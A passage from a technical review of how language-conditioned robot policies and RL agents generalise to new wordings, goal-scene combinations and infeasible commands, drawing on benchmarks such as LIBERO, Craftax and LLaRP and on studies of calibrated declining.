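How much variety is needed also depends on the tasks. Commands in the Object suite differ by a single noun, so they are easier to tell apart than those in the Spatial suite, which describe where the bowl is. A good pretrained encoder should also reduce the number of examples needed.

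### When paraphrases left large drops

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, obtained a much weaker result. They fine-tuned π0 by imitation on BridgeV2, a set of real robot recordings, with and without paraphrased commands. They tested both versions on INT-ACT, their suite of 50 simulated tasks. Each entry shows success before and after a change to the command.

| Change to the command | π0 without paraphrases | π0 with paraphrases |
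|---|---|---|
| A different verb | 47.6% → 38.5% | 56.6% → 45.1% |
| A description instead of a name, such as "purple object" for an eggplant | 59.8% → 43.1% | 70.5% → 41.3% |
| An added negation about an irrelevant object | 46.5% → 22.2% | 55.2% → 33.0% |

Training on paraphrases raised success with new verbs and with negation, but it also raised success with the original commands. When the verb was new, the policy kept about 80% of its success with the original commands, whether or not it had trained on paraphrases. Paraphrase training raised the share it kept under negation from 48% to 60%, but lowered the share it kept when a description replaced the object's name from 72% to 59%.

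Part of the difference from Li and colleagues' result comes from what the tests require. The policy has to find an object by its colour to follow "purple object", and it has to recognise that a negated command mentions something it should leave alone. Ordinary rewordings give it little practice at either.

The test with new verbs is the closest to Li and colleagues' experiment, and in it paraphrase training helped the policy find the right object. Fang and colleagues recorded how often the gripper came within 5 cm of that object. With paraphrase training, the rate was 98.6% of episodes both before and after the verb changed, while without paraphrases it fell from 99.0% to 88.9%. Even with paraphrase training, successful grasps fell by 2.8 points and completed tasks by 11.5, so most of the remaining drop occurred after the grasp. The policy may have misinterpreted where to put the object or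 carried out the movement badly.

Poor execution plausibly contributed, because π0 learned from real recordings and was then tested in a simulator. Li and colleagues trained and tested in the same simulator, and their policy completed over 80% of its tasks. There was also less lost performance to recover in INT-ACT. A new verb lowered π0's performance by 9.0 points before paraphrase training, whereas a paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's by 38.0.

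Fang and colleagues' comparison is also less controlled. Success with the original commands rose by 9 to 11 points, so the two versions differed in more than how they handled new wording. Another version of π0 started from the pretrained vision-language model and used only BridgeV2 as robot data, without paraphrases. It scored 58.0%, 61.5% and 39.2% on the changed commands, higher than the paraphrase-trained version in all three tests. In this setting, the choice of earlier robot training mattered more than the paraphrases.

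### Evidence from reinforcement learning

All these comparisons varied the wording during imitation learning. Yang and colleagues also added an RL stage with a reward for success, which raised their system's average on the standard LIBERO test from 95.6% to 97.4%, but they didn't test separately whether RL made it more robust to new wording.

Training with typos made Hill and colleagues' RL agents much better at following human commands. This is the closest direct evidence, though typos are one narrow kind of variety. Volovikova and colleagues' PPO agents also handled new paraphrases fairly well after training on several wordings for each goal, but that result doesn't show how much the extra wordings helped.

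In principle, paraphrase augmentation should suit RL, because a designer can choose a random wording at the start of each episode without collecting new demonstrations. If the agent misreads the wording and does the wrong task, it gets no reward. But this requires a reward that depends on whether the agent reached the goal. If a language model scores how well the behaviour matches the sentence, rewording the command may change the reward too.

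### Alternatives to adding paraphrases

In relabelling, a vision-language model writes new instructions based on a recording of what the robot did, rather than on the original command. These instructions can include details that the command left out, such as an object's colour or an intermediate step. Li and colleagues cite the example of DIAL (2023), which uses relabelling to broaden the range of instructions a policy can follow. TREAD, a related method, also divides long demonstrations into smaller tasks and gives each of them several instructions. However, the model may misdescribe the recording, and the policy then learns to associate the wrong words with the movement.

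An older approach translates each command into a compact task language before passing it to the policy. TALAR (2023) did this for RL by learning a task language from the changes that tasks make to the environment, training a translator from ordinary sentences into that language, and training the policy on the result. The policy then has far fewer inputs to learn, but the translator still needs varied sentences for training. If the translator turns an impossible request into the code for a familiar task, the policy cannot detect the error.

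A third approach changes the architecture. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding*, Yin and Zhang (2026) argue that VLAs are sensitive to wording because of their design. According to Li and colleagues, Yin and Zhang's method extracts the meaning of the task separately and retrains the action-generating part of the policy on that meaning. Kim and colleagues' results lend the argument about design some support, since a π0.5 whose vision-language model stayed frozen still handled paraphrases badly. But Li and colleagues removed most of OpenVLA's performance drop from rewording without changing its architecture, so a new design isn't always necessary. They also found no matched training control or test on withheld phrasings in earlier work on such remedies, including Yin and Zhang's.

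### What more wordings cannot teach

Suppose the kitchen robot trains on 21 wordings for each of its ten commands. The 210 instructions still correspond to the same ten tasks. The augmented objective has more sentences but the same demonstrations, and the RL version has the same ten goals. Neither includes an example of putting the cream cheese on the plate, or of staying still when an instruction mentions a refrigerator that isn't there.

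The table-lookup robot could pass both the tests on withheld paraphrases and the wrong-instruction probe if it had 210 rows and a good rule for finding the row nearest to an instruction. These tests usefully show that the policy recognises its ten tasks under more descriptions, but not how it responds to a request for anything else.

More paraphrases could make some of these errors more likely. If the robot learns that many sentences about the stove mean turning it on, "turn off the stove" may resemble several training sentences instead of one. The objective doesn't penalise the robot for turning the stove on in response. The designer has to correct this by adding the missing command and the right behaviour, which may be a new task or no movement.

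## How much variety of goals and scenes training needs

Training on extra wordings helps a policy recognise tasks it already knows. But to follow a new instruction such as "put the cream cheese on the plate", the kitchen robot has to combine what it learned about the cream cheese in one task with what it learned about the plate in another. Whether it can depends on which combinations of goals and scenes it trained on. Researchers have tested this with RL agents and with robot policies trained by imitation.

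### A grid of verbs and objects

Suppose every command consists of a verb and an object, so that each cell of a grid is one command:

| | Find | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil | In training | In training |
| Mug | In training | In training |
| Helicopter | In training | Only in the test |

If training contained only "find the helicopter" and "lift the pencil", the agent could ignore the verb, because the object alone would determine what to do. Adding "find the pencil" rules this out for the pencil, but the agent could still learn to obey the verb for pencils and find the helicopter whatever the verb. Such a rule has to list the objects for which the verb matters, so it gets longer with each object that appears with both verbs, while the rule "do what the verb says" stays the same length. Training more objects with both verbs therefore makes the correct rule simpler by comparison, though it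 never makes the wrong one impossible.

In one idealised case, a few cells determine all the others. Suppose the policy scores a behaviour by adding a part for the verb v and a part for the object o, so that f(v, o) = α(v) + β(o). Then

f(lift, helicopter) = f(find, helicopter) + f(lift, pencil) − f(find, pencil)

In the grid of verbs and objects, three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth. With ten verbs and ten objects, a lookup table would need all 100 cells, but 19 are enough to determine the rest if shared verbs and objects link them together. A staircase pattern links them this way because each new cell keeps either the verb or the object of the one before.

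Placing objects in LIBERO's Goal suite gives a grid with few such links:

| | On the plate | On the stove | On the cabinet | On the rack | In the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | Trained | Trained | Trained | | |
| Wine bottle | | | Trained | Trained | |
| Cream cheese | | | | | Trained |

"Put the wine bottle on the plate" completes a rectangle of objects and destinations, because the ten tasks already include putting the bottle on the cabinet, the bowl on the cabinet, and the bowl on the plate. "Put the cream cheese on the plate" doesn't complete a rectangle, because the cream cheese shares no destination with another object in these tasks. A policy could still follow that instruction with help from pretraining or other task suites, but these ten tasks alone don't show how.

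Zhou and colleagues point out that the standard LIBERO test only repeats the training tasks. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that tests new combinations. The best model tested, π0.5, succeeded in 64.0% of episodes with new spatial combinations but only 21.2% with new task combinations. The paper also reports that a structured "Stair" pattern is an effective way to choose training combinations.

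A low score on a new combination of goal and scene can come from trouble with the movement, even when the policy interpreted the command correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) uses LIBERO tasks in which the object and the destination may both be familiar but the path between them is new, so the robot has to join parts of movements from separate tasks. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) makes failures easier to interpret by changing only the destination, the target object or the surrounding scene in each test. A separate set of tests uses target objects that the robot never handled in training.

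### What helped an RL agent combine familiar words

In *Emergent Systematic Generalization in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an RL agent on some verb-object combinations and tested it on the rest. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room containing two objects. It earned a reward for finding or lifting the right object, and the episode ended without reward if it chose the wrong one. Finding meant standing within two metres of the object and looking at it, and lifting meant holding it more than half a metre up for two seconds.

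The agent learned to find all 43 objects but practised lifting only 31 of them. It then lifted the other 12 on command with near-perfect accuracy. In a harder experiment, the agent learned to lift every object in a set and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It put the objects it had only practised lifting in the right place more than 90% of the time. Both tests were easier than they would be for a real robot, because the movement needed to lift an object in the simulator hardly depended on its shape.

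The agent did worse with fewer filled cells. In a version with ten objects, it practised putting only three of them on the bed and succeeded with the other seven in 63% of trials. The clearest evidence about numbers comes from negation. The agent learned commands such as "find a box" for every object, and negated commands such as "find [something that is] not a box" for some of them. The test used negated commands for the others.

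| Words negated in training | Success on training commands | Success on new negated commands |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The room held two objects, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. After training with six words, the agent did worse than that because it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. During training, it had been rewarded for approaching that object whenever a command named it. Even a score of 78%, corrected for guessing, means that the agent understood only about 56% of the commands.

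The agent's view of the scene also mattered. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the ten-object putting task in a flat grid world seen from above, where the agent succeeded with 40% of new combinations. When they centred the view on the agent, success rose to 60%, close to the 63% in the 3D room. Simply hiding part of the grid didn't have this effect. With a centred view, an object one step to the left looks the same wherever the agent stands, so what it learns in one place is easier to reuse in another.

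The agent scored 100% on new pairs of colour and shape, while a classifier with nearly the same network scored 80%. The classifier had learned from one still image per command, whereas the agent saw the objects from many positions as it approached them. The researchers attribute the gap in scores to this variety of views. A robot trained by imitation could also get varied views from its recordings, so the result doesn't show that reward itself helps a policy combine words.

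### LLaRP and 150,000 instructions

Szot and colleagues trained LLaRP with PPO on far more instructions, 150,000 in all, for moving objects around simulated houses. The wording came from templates and their rephrasings, and the agent earned rewards only for completing a task or part of one. The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 unseen tasks in new houses.

| System | All unseen tasks | New wording | New behaviour |
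|---|---|---|---|
| LLaRP | 42% | 38% | 45% |
| Memory network with the pretrained text encoder Flan-T5 | 25% | 23% | 28% |
| LLaRP's design without language pretraining | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| ChatGPT as a planner, without robot training | 22% | 21% | 23% |

Most of the trained agents succeeded almost every time on the training instructions, even in new houses, so the new instructions caused LLaRP's drop to 42%. The three RL agents trained on the same 150,000 instructions, but their success rates on unseen tasks ranged from 17% to 42%. Much of LLaRP's advantage therefore came from its pretrained language model, so the number of training instructions alone can't predict generalisation.

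LLaRP did better on new behaviour than on new wording, perhaps because the wording tests include requests such as "I am hungry for something sweet and healthy", from which the agent has to infer a suitable object. Some of the new behaviours are simpler, such as moving a new object in a familiar way. LLaRP also has ready-made skills that carry out the movement.

The number of instructions is also a poor measure of their variety. None of LLaRP's 150,000 training tasks involved moving more than two objects, and all the systems did badly when tested with three. LLaRP was capable of the longer task, though. Szot and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 three-object episodes, and it reached near-perfect performance on them after 500,000 steps.

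Szot and colleagues also compared RL with imitation, using demonstrations from a fully trained LLaRP. With equal numbers of episodes and demonstrations, RL did better at every amount they tried, and its lead was largest at small amounts. RL is also more practical here because each new instruction needs a reward instead of a full demonstration.

### Naming what the agent achieved

Even rewards are hard to supply for thousands of goals, and an agent that rarely succeeds learns little from them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, therefore let a language model name what the agent had achieved. An agent that fails to make a pickaxe may have collected wood along the way, and its episode is then a useful example of "collect wood". Their method, OIR, works in a loop:

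1. The agent plays Craftax under instructions from a small buffer.
2. A program describes each episode in words, and a language model suggests instructions that the agent could have been following.
3. A text encoder compares each suggestion with each step of the episode. If their vectors are similar enough, the step counts as a success.
4. The agent learns from these relabelled episodes by RL, and new suggestions replace old ones in the buffer. Suggestions that the agent follows only some of the time have priority.

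OIR trained without the game's own rewards. It averaged a 33.1% success rate on Craftax's 22 standard goals and completed about ten of them at least some of the time. The three comparison methods, including one that received the game's true rewards, each completed fewer than four. OIR placed a table in 95.8% of attempts and defeated a zombie in 87.8%, and the other methods learned to do neither. OIR did worse than the agent with true rewards on "wake up", possibly because the buffer rarely contained that instruction and OIR forgot it.

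The researchers also reworded each goal in six ways. The comparison agents scored about the same on the new wordings as on the originals, but both scores were low and came from the same few goals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that these agents repeat a few shallow actions whatever the command, which would be an RL example of collapse. This is plausible, since an agent that always gathers wood would succeed at "collect wood" under any wording. But the researchers inferred it from success rates, and an agent that understood every wording of three easy goals and couldn't do the rest would produce the same pattern. Giving the agents another goal's instruction and checking what they did would distinguish the two explanations.

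The test also provides little evidence about new goals, because its unseen instructions are new wordings of the same 22. Relabelling depends on how accurate the comparison in step 3 is. With a lower similarity threshold, the agent learned faster at first but did worse later, which the researchers attribute to rewards for incomplete tasks.

### New combinations of goals

Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, tested new combinations of goals in Craftax. An episode counts as a success only if the agent achieves every goal in the instruction, triggers no other achievement and then signals that it has finished, so an agent that collects everything it finds fails.

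In the SuperIgor system, a language model turns each instruction into several possible plans, and an agent learns by PPO to carry them out one step at a time. Training starts with plans that need a single skill, then adds plans with at most one skill the agent hasn't yet mastered. Afterwards, the researchers fine-tune the language model to prefer the plans that worked best, and the cycle repeats.

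SuperIgor completed 21% of the combined training tasks, such as crafting a furnace and then collecting wood, and 20% of their paraphrases. Agents that received instructions without SuperIgor's plans completed 8% of the training tasks. On new combinations of goals that it had practised in other instructions, SuperIgor completed 12% to 17%. An agent with plans written by people did better on the new combinations, completing about 22%, but this was down from 43% on the training combinations. The researchers emphasise that SuperIgor's drop was smaller, and suggest that learning several plans per instruction helped.

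A comparison with equal amounts of training lends some support to their explanation. SuperIgor reached 17% success on new combinations, against 11% for a version whose language model never adapted. Removing the less successful plans without adapting the language model raised success in training from 30% to 34%, but not success on new combinations, which was 10%. The full system scored 36% on the combined training tasks in this comparison but 21% in the results above, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. In both sets of results, the agent failed at most new combinations even though training had included every part of them.

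### Why goals and scenes have to vary together

In a verb-object grid, the right behaviour can often be built by adding the parts. This doesn't work for commands and scenes. Suppose a bowl and a tub of cream cheese can each be on the left or on the right:

| Command | Scene A: bowl left, cheese right | Scene B: cheese left, bowl right |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the bowl" | Reach left | Reach right |
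| "Pick up the cream cheese" | Reach right | Reach left |

If training covers only the top row, the policy can ignore the command and choose based on the scene. If it covers only the column for scene A, the policy can ignore where the objects are and choose based on the command. If it covers only the bowl in scene A and the cheese in scene B, the policy can succeed by always reaching left.

Training on three of the four cells can still lead to the wrong prediction for the fourth. If "reach left" scores +1, "reach right" scores −1, and the cell for the cheese in scene B is left out, the rectangle rule predicts (−1) + (−1) − (+1) = −3. That is a strong preference for reaching right, but the correct reach is left. No sum of a scene part and a command part can fit all four cells, because the scores on the two diagonals would need the same total, while one diagonal needs positive scores and the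 other negative ones. To get all four right, the policy has to use the command to pick out an object in the image and reach for it.

LIBERO's Goal suite resembles a single column of this table, with ten commands in one scene. Its Object suite is closer to a diagonal, with one command for each scene. This explains how a policy, including one trained with RL, can do well on both suites and still go to the wrong place when someone swaps two objects.

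### Several commands for one scene

Recording a robot under many commands in every scene is expensive. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, instead add alternative commands and actions to existing recordings. If a robot drove straight down a walkway, their method may add an example in which it turns right at an orange table. For navigation, it has four steps:

1. A simple rule labels each stretch of a recording with one of six basic commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
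2. A small policy learns to follow the basic commands.
3. Where one stretch ends and another begins, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done and the basic command that would start it.
4. The small policy generates the matching actions, which join the training data with the new instruction and the original image.

A lower bound on mutual information explains why this should help. Let c be the basic command that describes an action a. Because c comes from a, it can't reveal more about the instruction l than a does, so in a scene s

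I(a; l | s) ≥ I(c; l | s) = H(c | s) − H(c | l, s)

If every recording goes straight at a junction, H(c | s) is zero there and the bound guarantees nothing. If turning left, turning right and going straight are equally common there, and each instruction implies one of them, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A policy that ignored its instruction could not fit these data well. The bound describes the training data, so it can't guarantee that a policy will follow instructions correctly in a new place.

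Glossop and colleagues trained a VLA by imitation on the enlarged data and tested it with 27 prompts in three real environments. They report a 27% improvement over the same kind of policy trained without the added examples. They also call this a doubling of the success rate, so the 27% must mean percentage points. They found a similar gain for a robot arm that had to pick up objects with others nearby.

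The added examples contain no images of what the robot would see after it turned, so the policy learns only how to start each alternative. This may be enough if the first movements commit the policy to a task, as they seem to in LIBERO's Goal kitchen.

### One command in several scenes

Chen, Hou and colleagues did the opposite of CAST by keeping the command fixed and changing the scene. Their tests had shown that π0.5 repeated familiar movements when objects changed places, so they made a second version of each LIBERO demonstration, usually by mirroring the positions of the objects and the path of the robot's hand. A controller replayed the new path in the simulator, and they kept the successful recordings.

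They also changed how the policy learned from these pairs. Ordinary training draws examples at random, so the two versions of a demonstration may influence the policy at different times. Their paired training puts both in the same update and adds their losses:

L_pair = L(s, l, a) + L(s′, l, a′)

Here s and s′ are the two scenes, l is the shared command, and a and a′ are the different movements it requires in them. The table compares three versions of π0.5 trained by imitation for the same number of steps. Results are averages over three runs, and both tests come from LIBERO-PRO.

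| Suite | Test | Original data | With added scenes | Added scenes and paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Swapped objects | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Object | Swapped objects | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | Swapped objects | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | Swapped objects | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Spatial | New goal | 22.3% | 18.5% | 22.1% |
| Object | New goal | 23.0% | 37.3% | 31.3% |
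| Goal | New goal | 20.6% | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Long | New goal | 19.5% | 22.3% | 22.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the added scenes. Paired training added two to five points for swapped objects on three suites and didn't consistently help with new goals. More demonstrations of the original kind didn't help. When Chen, Hou and colleagues used 100% of the original data instead of 25%, success with swapped objects changed by less than five points on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on the Object suite.

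The policy learned to use only the parts of a command that varied in training. When a Spatial command named a new destination, the official π0.5 still completed the original task in 29 of 30 episodes, while the version with added scenes and paired training did so in only 3. When the command named a new object, both versions still usually moved the bowl. Every Spatial command in training asks for the same black bowl, so the policy never had to use the object's name to choose what to move. The researchers also fine-tuned different parts of the network in the two versions, but this wouldn't explain why destination errors became rare and object errors didn't.

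#### When a changed scene looks the same

In an early attempt, Chen, Hou and colleagues mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94.2% to 23.8%. With left-right mirroring, it was 93.2%. They explain that front-back mirroring changes the movement the robot has to make but leaves the most noticeable objects in similar parts of the image, so the policy receives nearly the same input with two different movements to copy.

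This explanation is probably right but may be incomplete, because a policy that couldn't tell the two scenes apart and picked a movement at random should still succeed about half the time. The trained policy may have switched between the movements during an episode, or learned both badly. In either case, the camera images in the training data have to show which action the scene requires.

Visible differences alone weren't enough either. The policy trained only on the Object suite with left-right mirroring succeeded with swapped objects 1% of the time. The model in the table reached about 71% after training on all four suites with a different fine-tuning method, so the broader mix of tasks may have contributed.

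#### The same number of demonstrations in more layouts

The strongest evidence that variety matters more than quantity comes from an experiment by Chen, Hou and colleagues in which a real robot arm had to put one of four objects in a box. Every policy learned from 400 demonstrations. The standard policy had 100 per object in a single layout, while the others had 25 per object in each of four layouts (the original and three mirrored versions).

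| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts and paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Positions in no training layout | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New white coffee can in a new position | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts accounts for most of the rise from 3 to 35 successes. The further five from paired training could easily be chance. In the single layout, a policy trained on only 100 demonstrations did about as badly with objects in new positions as the one trained on 400, so the extra 300 helped very little with new positions. The result applies only to new scenes, because the robot had already learned the task and the four objects and was not tested on any other task with them.

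Some datasets already contain the necessary variety. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, the drawer, slider and switch are in different places in each training scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues paired examples with the same command from different scenes, without adding any demonstrations. The share of tests in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, although they trained each version only once.

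RL on the original scenes and commands didn't replace this variety. In earlier results, it left the standard π0.5 almost unchanged on altered tasks. After the same RL stage, the versions with added scenes still led on every suite when objects were swapped, though their lead shrank on Long. RL that changed the layout between episodes could in principle provide the missing scenes, but this experiment didn't test that.

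### Whether there is a threshold

The most precise estimate of how many different instructions a model needs comes from experiments on text. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small language models from scratch to edit strings of letters. Each instruction was a rule, such as replacing "iss" with "art", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every model had a million training examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, and most of the shift from failure to success happened at around 400.

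The threshold moved when the researchers varied the strings as well as the rules. They tested some models on strings in which the letters to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times:

| Occurrences in each training string | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 20 | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 62% | 94% | 94% |

Training on 500 rules with varied strings worked better than training on 1,000 rules with only one occurrence per string. The strings play a role similar to a robot's scenes, so the number of commands a model needs depends on how varied its other inputs are.

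Generalisation also depends on how the training rules differ. When every rule used the same restricted pattern, such as letters that each appear three times in a row, the models got 0% on less restricted rules. Training on a mix of three such patterns let them generalise. In a follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), the same researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on algebra and found that variety also has a drawback. With a fixed amount of data, adding rules from outside a specialism improved performance on harder problems within it, but only up to a point.

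These numbers don't transfer to robots. A string rule spells out exactly which letters to change, and the model can copy the replacement from the instruction. A robot has to connect "cream cheese" with something it sees and then move its arm correctly. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues' agent needed to practise lifting only 31 different objects before it could lift new ones almost perfectly, whereas LLaRP failed at most unseen tasks after 150,000 instructions. For robots too, though, a fixed amount of data can teach more when it covers more distinct cases, as it did for the robot arm with four layouts.

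In some experiments with the text models, between 10% and 50% of the training examples contained a rule that didn't apply, and the right answer was to leave the string unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules then defaulted to leaving every string unchanged when they received a new rule, so they scored perfectly on the rules that didn't apply and failed on all the others.

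## How a policy can learn when to decline a command

The text models that left every string unchanged when given a new rule had learned to decline, but not when to do so. A robot can make the same mistake, or the opposite one of attempting every command. Which mistake is worse depends on the value of each outcome and how likely the command is to be feasible.

### When declining pays

Suppose a command is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, an attempt succeeds with probability q and earns a reward of 1. If it is infeasible, declining earns d. Every other outcome earns nothing. The expected returns are

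attempt: pq  decline: (1 − p)d

so the robot should attempt the command when pq > (1 − p)d, which rearranges to

p > d / (q + d)

With q = 0.9 and d = 1, the threshold is 0.53, so the robot should attempt any command that is at least slightly more likely than not to be feasible. With d = 0, the threshold is zero, and declining is never better than attempting, however unlikely the command is to be feasible. Robotics researchers usually reward only completed tasks, which sets d to zero.

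The threshold also depends on skill. At q = 0.3 it rises to 0.77, so a clumsy robot would decline many commands that are probably feasible. Declining them may suit a user who can do the job another way, but during training it would deprive the robot of practice on the tasks it does worst.

Penalties for wrong choices also move the threshold. If attempting an infeasible command carries a penalty c, perhaps because the robot breaks something, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(q + c + d). If declining a feasible command carries a penalty f instead, the threshold becomes d/(q + d + f). With q = 0.9 and d = 1, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 0.69 in the first case and lowers it to 0.34 in the second.

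To apply this rule, a robot needs an estimate of p that depends on both the scene and the command. The robot arms that started moving in response to every infeasible command showed no sign of using such an estimate.

### Three safeguards on the same robot arm

Jang and colleagues tried to make their six checkpoints hold still when the command specified no task. Their simplest safeguard was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the command. It failed to stop any of the policies, increased the number of unrequested tasks that three of them completed, and damaged responses to valid commands. SmolVLA's success rate on its own instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies evidently treated the sentence as more text about which task to do. They were tested with only one phrasing, but nothing in their training would have taught them to follow a condition, however it was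 worded.

The next safeguard was a gate outside the policy, which checks whether the command makes any difference to the first action:

1. Before the robot moves, the policy produces one chunk of actions for the command and one for an empty string, from the same image and random noise.
2. The gate measures the distance between the two chunks, after scaling each dimension of the action by how much it usually varies.
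3. If the distance is above a threshold, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise it holds still for the whole episode.

Jang and colleagues based the threshold on how much each policy's results vary by chance. They ran the policy ten times on the same instruction and image, with different noise each time, and measured the distance between every pair of results. They repeated this for 50 starting states and set the threshold so that 95% of the distances fell below it.

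The table shows the effect of both safeguards. The last column gives the range over the empty string, "do something" and "xxx".

| Checkpoint | Success on own instruction | With added sentence | With gate | Held still by gate when no task was given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
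| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |

On five checkpoints, the gate worked well and wrongly stopped at most 5% of valid commands. On π0.5, it stopped 22% of valid commands, mostly in three tasks, and let through 34% of the episodes where the command was "xxx". One of the three tasks was putting the bowl on the plate, which π0.5 usually does without a command. This kind of gate is bound to have trouble with requests for the default behaviour, because they barely change the policy's action.

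The gate also has to be applied at the start. For the fine-tuned GR00T, the actions for two different valid instructions were within the threshold of each other in 11% of cases at the first step and in 95% at step 75, by which time the robot had usually touched something. A later check would therefore have stopped valid commands too.

Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on infeasible commands, but it probably wouldn't detect them reliably. The gate checks whether the text changes the action, and an infeasible command, such as opening a refrigerator that isn't there, can also change the action.

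### Fine-tuning a policy to hold still

The third safeguard changed the policy itself. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T by imitation on 200 demonstrations from the Goal suite. In 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, one of eight irrelevant sentences or a random string of letters, and made zero movement the correct action. They trained three versions that differed only in the random seed, and compared them with the version of GR00T fine-tuned in the same way but with no instructions replaced.

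| Measure | No replaced instructions | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on own instruction | 92.5% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Held still when no task was given | 0% | 87.5–100% | 1.0–57.0% | 25.0–81.0% |
| Held still when the object was absent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the empty string, "do something", "xxx" and six irrelevant sentences absent from the training data. With the first three inputs, none of the three versions completed a task in any of 1,800 episodes, and the robot almost never touched anything. But in two versions the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. An error of 0.17 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over 300 steps if it is always in the same direction, so a policy that represents "stop" as zero movement must be extremely precise. A separate stop action would avoid this problem.

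Fine-tuning did not stop the policy from acting on commands that named absent objects. The three fine-tuned versions started moving every time and completed an unrelated task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% without the extra examples. Jang and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to recognize text that contains no task, but not to judge whether a task can be carried out. The training data did not require that judgment, because every sentence phrased as a task came with a demonstration, so the policy could decide whether to move from the text alone.

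### Training on impossible requests

To learn to recognize when a requested object is missing, a policy needs training examples in which the command looks normal but the object isn't there. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) called IVA on such examples. IVA can output words as well as movements, so it can tell the user when there is a problem with a command. If a user asks it to close a blue safe when the scene contains only a jar, it should reply that it can't see a safe and ask whether the user means the jar.

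IVA learned by imitation on nine simulated tasks, with 800 episodes for each. About 20% of the episodes contained an absurd request, such as opening an elephant. About 65% contained a plausible mistake in a tenth of their steps, usually the name of an object from a related task. The rest kept the original commands and movements.

In tests with 25 episodes per task, IVA detected all the plausible mistakes. The paper's text says it also detected 97.8% of absurd requests, but the per-task results average 95.6%. The same type of model without these examples detected none. On valid commands, IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and the comparison model 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

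This result is much better than that of holding still for nonsense, but the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Each task has its own objects, so IVA may have learned to expect "jar" in the jar scene and treat any other noun as a mistake. Asking for a second object that is in the scene would test whether IVA looks for the object named in the command. Hsieh and colleagues also don't report how often IVA objected to valid commands. It failed on 57% of them, and some of those failures could have been refusals.

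### What reinforcement learning does to refusals

In RL, a designer can reward declining directly. The clearest evidence on the effect of such a reward comes from language models. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

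Every training problem had an answer, so p was always 1 and a refusal could never earn a reward. Training therefore made refusals less likely in general, just as it made the stop option less likely in the earlier toy policy.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which another language model, o3-mini, wrote by deleting a necessary fact, making it ambiguous or introducing a contradiction. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. This is the rule from the start of this section, with d = 1. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on the mixed problems.

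| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Accuracy on school maths | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

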